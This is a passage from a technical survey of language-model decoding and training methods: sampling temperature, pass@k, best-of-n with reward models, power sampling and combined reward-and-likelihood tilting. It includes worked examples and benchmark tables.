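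*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy depends on how tightly the algorithm limits each update, how many updates it makes on the same batch, and how varied the training data are. The paper also links larger drops in entropy to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a less reliable guide to its accuracy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite problem, an "entropy explosion", in which outputs become so random that the model learns little from its rewards.

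Most of these measurements come from training with automatic correctness checks, not learned reward models. Outputs can therefore become less diverse even when there are no reward model errors to exploit. With a learned reward model, the answers that remain may also be wrong.

### Decoding temperature and the supply of candidates

A higher T gives best-of-n a more varied pool of candidates, but for any single problem, more draws do not call for a higher T. Pass@k always increases with the chance p that one draw is correct, so the T that is best for one draw is also best for a thousand. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) and *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) both make this point.

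The best T can still rise with k when the same T has to be used for many problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time at a low T, and solves them 70% and 2% of the time at a high T. With one draw, the average success rate is 45% at the low T and 36% at the high T. With 100 draws, the model solves the easy problem almost every time at both settings, but it solves the hard one only 10% of the time at the low T, compared with 87% at the high T. The averages are then 55% and 93%.

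In general, a small proportional increase in p adds most to pass@k when p is about 1/k. Much easier problems are already solved, and much harder ones remain unsolved. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes a similar "Goldilocks" effect and predicts that the best T therefore depends little on the mix of very easy and very hard questions in a test.

The experiments broadly fit this account. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* cites an early result for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, whose best T was about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) combined several answers to each mathematics problem and found a single broad peak in accuracy as T increased. Lower temperatures tended to be better with fewer samples. The best T was lowest for models that had only been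 pretrained, higher for models trained to follow instructions, and highest for models trained on the task itself.

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solved different problems at different temperatures. Spreading the samples across several temperatures instead of using one raised scores by 7.3 points, averaged over four language models and five tests.

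Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer whenever it appears. A reward model often can't do this, which changes the best T. *CarBoN* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter language model on MATH-500 with 1 to 64 candidates. Lower temperatures gave higher accuracy at every number of candidates, whether the final answer was the reward model's top choice or the result of a majority or weighted vote. However, at very low T, extra candidates improved accuracy little, especially with voting, and at T = 1.6 accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers chose T = 0.8 as a compromise.

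A high T may also make the reward model's scores less reliable, because it produces text unlike the reward model's training data. *CarBoN* cites a report that sampling at T = 1 sometimes made a model switch to Chinese characters mid-solution. A reward model trained on ordinary solutions is unlikely to score such text reliably.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) addresses an extreme version of this problem. Its method uses gradients from a reward model to guide a language model that fills in many tokens at once. Before the language model settles on a token, the method can give the reward model a weighted blend of the possible tokens, a kind of input the reward model was not trained on. The more uncertain the language model is, the further the blend lies from any real token, so the method relies more on sampled tokens when uncertainty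 is high. This is only indirect evidence about T, since high-temperature text still consists of real tokens. A direct test would draw candidates at several values of T and score them with both a proxy and a gold model.

Suppose that, in the three-class example, raising T makes exploits ten times as common, at 0.1%, and good answers slightly rarer, at 8%. The highest average true reward from best-of-n would then fall from 1.97 to 1.74, and it would be reached after 42 draws instead of 57. A developer who tuned n at one value of T would need to tune it again at another.

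### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Lowering T makes likely tokens more likely, but it can make the most likely answer less likely. Suppose someone asks whether 91 is prime. The model starts with "No" 40% of the time and then always continues with "it is 7 × 13". It starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and then gives one of three bogus explanations, each equally often. The correct answer is the most likely, at 40%, followed by three wrong ones at 20% each. Lowering T makes the model start with "Yes" more often, so it gives the correct answer less often.

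At T = 0.5, the model squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them. The first word is "No" with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31%, and the three explanations remain equally likely after "Yes". Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives 0.16 for the correct answer and 0.04 for each wrong one, so after rescaling, the correct answer has probability 0.16 / 0.28 = 57%.

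| Answer | Original | T = 0.5, token by token | Whole answers squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, it is 7 × 13 | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| Yes, first explanation | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| Yes, second explanation | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| Yes, third explanation | 20% | 23% | 14% |

Lowering T made the most likely answer less likely. At T = 0 the model would always say "Yes". This happens because token-by-token sampling favours words whose possible continuations have the highest total probability, while sharpening whole answers favours words that lead to at least one very likely continuation.

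Sharpening whole answers is not always better. If the correct answer had three equally common phrasings, and the wrong answer had a single phrasing more common than any of them, sharpening would favour the wrong answer.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from whole answers sharpened in this way, which they call the power distribution. Each answer's probability is proportional to ref(y)^α, where α is above 1. The method uses no reward model, but it has the same mathematical form as tilting, because:

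ref(y)^α = ref(y) × exp((α − 1) × ln ref(y))

This is a tilted distribution whose reward is the language model's own log-probability, with a reward temperature of 1/(α − 1). With α = 4, the value Karan and Du found best, the reward temperature is one third.

Their algorithm samples from it with Metropolis-Hastings. It writes a block of 192 tokens, then takes ten steps that propose new endings, as in QUEST, but at T = 0.25. It then adds another block and repeats the process, up to 3,072 tokens. For an answer of average length, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

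The table shows percentage accuracy on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Language model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low T | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
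| | Low T | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in all six comparisons, but low temperature alone produced much of the gain over ordinary sampling, including 19 of the 25 points for the Qwen model on MATH500. Power sampling's largest advantage over reinforcement learning in Karan and Du's results was 59.8 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, but the GRPO-trained model in that comparison had become worse at programming than the original.

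Karan and Du also report that power sampling preserves diversity. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the original model's at large k, where GRPO's levelled off. This is surprising because the target distribution raises probabilities to the fourth power. Part of the reason may be that the sampler doesn't fully converge in only ten steps per block, so separate runs could settle on different answers. Pass@k also doesn't measure whether the correct solutions differ from one another.

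Other results are less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, accuracy was 13.8% with power sampling, 9.6% with ordinary sampling at T = 0.6, and 13.3% when always choosing the most probable token. On 90 problems from earlier years, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%, and always choosing the most probable token scored 11.1%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Language models often assign high probability to repetitive text, so this looks like over-optimisation with log-probability as the proxy.

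The same paper tested a version that makes changes only at selected decision points. That version's pass@16 was 24.2%, compared with 30.0% for ordinary sampling, so it did reduce diversity.

Several follow-up papers try to make the chain move faster. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that most tokens are nearly certain, so rewriting from a random position wastes effort. They concentrate changes where the model's entropy is high. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses replica exchange between a chain with a low α and one with a high α.

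### Tuning both temperatures

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino combine the power distribution with a reward:

new probability ∝ ref(y)^α × exp(proxy reward / β)

α controls how much the result depends on the reference model, and β how much it depends on the reward model. Unlike β, α can change the balance between equally rewarded answers. In the prime example, 29 is five times as common as 31 at α = 1, 2.2 times as common at α = 0.5, and 25 times as common at α = 2. An α below 1 therefore increases variety among correct answers, but it also makes rare exploits more common.

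A higher α has the opposite effect. In the three-class example, if each class is a single answer, the highest true reward that tilting achieves rises from 0.85 at α = 1 to 1.31 at α = 2 and 1.83 at α = 4, where the best β is about 0.17. Raising α penalises exploits because they are rare, and lowering β restores the advantage of good answers over ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues choose the two settings, α and 1/β, by using gradient ascent to maximise accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. In one test, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, answered multiple-choice science questions. They paired it with an artificial reward model that favoured the wrong answer at a chosen rate, tuned the settings on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Without a reward model, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 63.4% with ordinary sampling and 66.1% when it always chose its top answer.

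The tuned combination generally did better than either the language model or the reward model alone. When the reward model was nearly always right, the best α was close to zero, so the language model had little influence. When the reward model was moderately accurate, the best α was larger. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best 1/β became negative, which reversed the reward model's preferences. A version restricted to α = 1 and positive β, which is essentially Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune, gave such a reward model no weight.

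This test has only two to five possible answers per question, so it doesn't involve a search that could uncover rare exploits. The reward model's errors are also artificial. A real reward model might be wrong mainly on unusual answers, and 200 calibration questions could miss those errors.

The second test used GSM8K and longer answers, but no learned reward model. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions per question, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues combined the scores using a tuned weight for each model, then picked a solution by a version of soft best-of-n. This usually beat picking the solution scored highest by any one model or by the unweighted sum. The weights explain this, because Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, had by far the largest weight when one of the two weakest models wrote the solutions. When Phi-3.5-mini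 wrote them, every method brought only a slight improvement.

Always taking the solution with the highest weighted score did better than sampling in most cases, so the gains did not come from random selection. This result suggests that the tuned score was accurate enough for greedy selection among 200 candidates.
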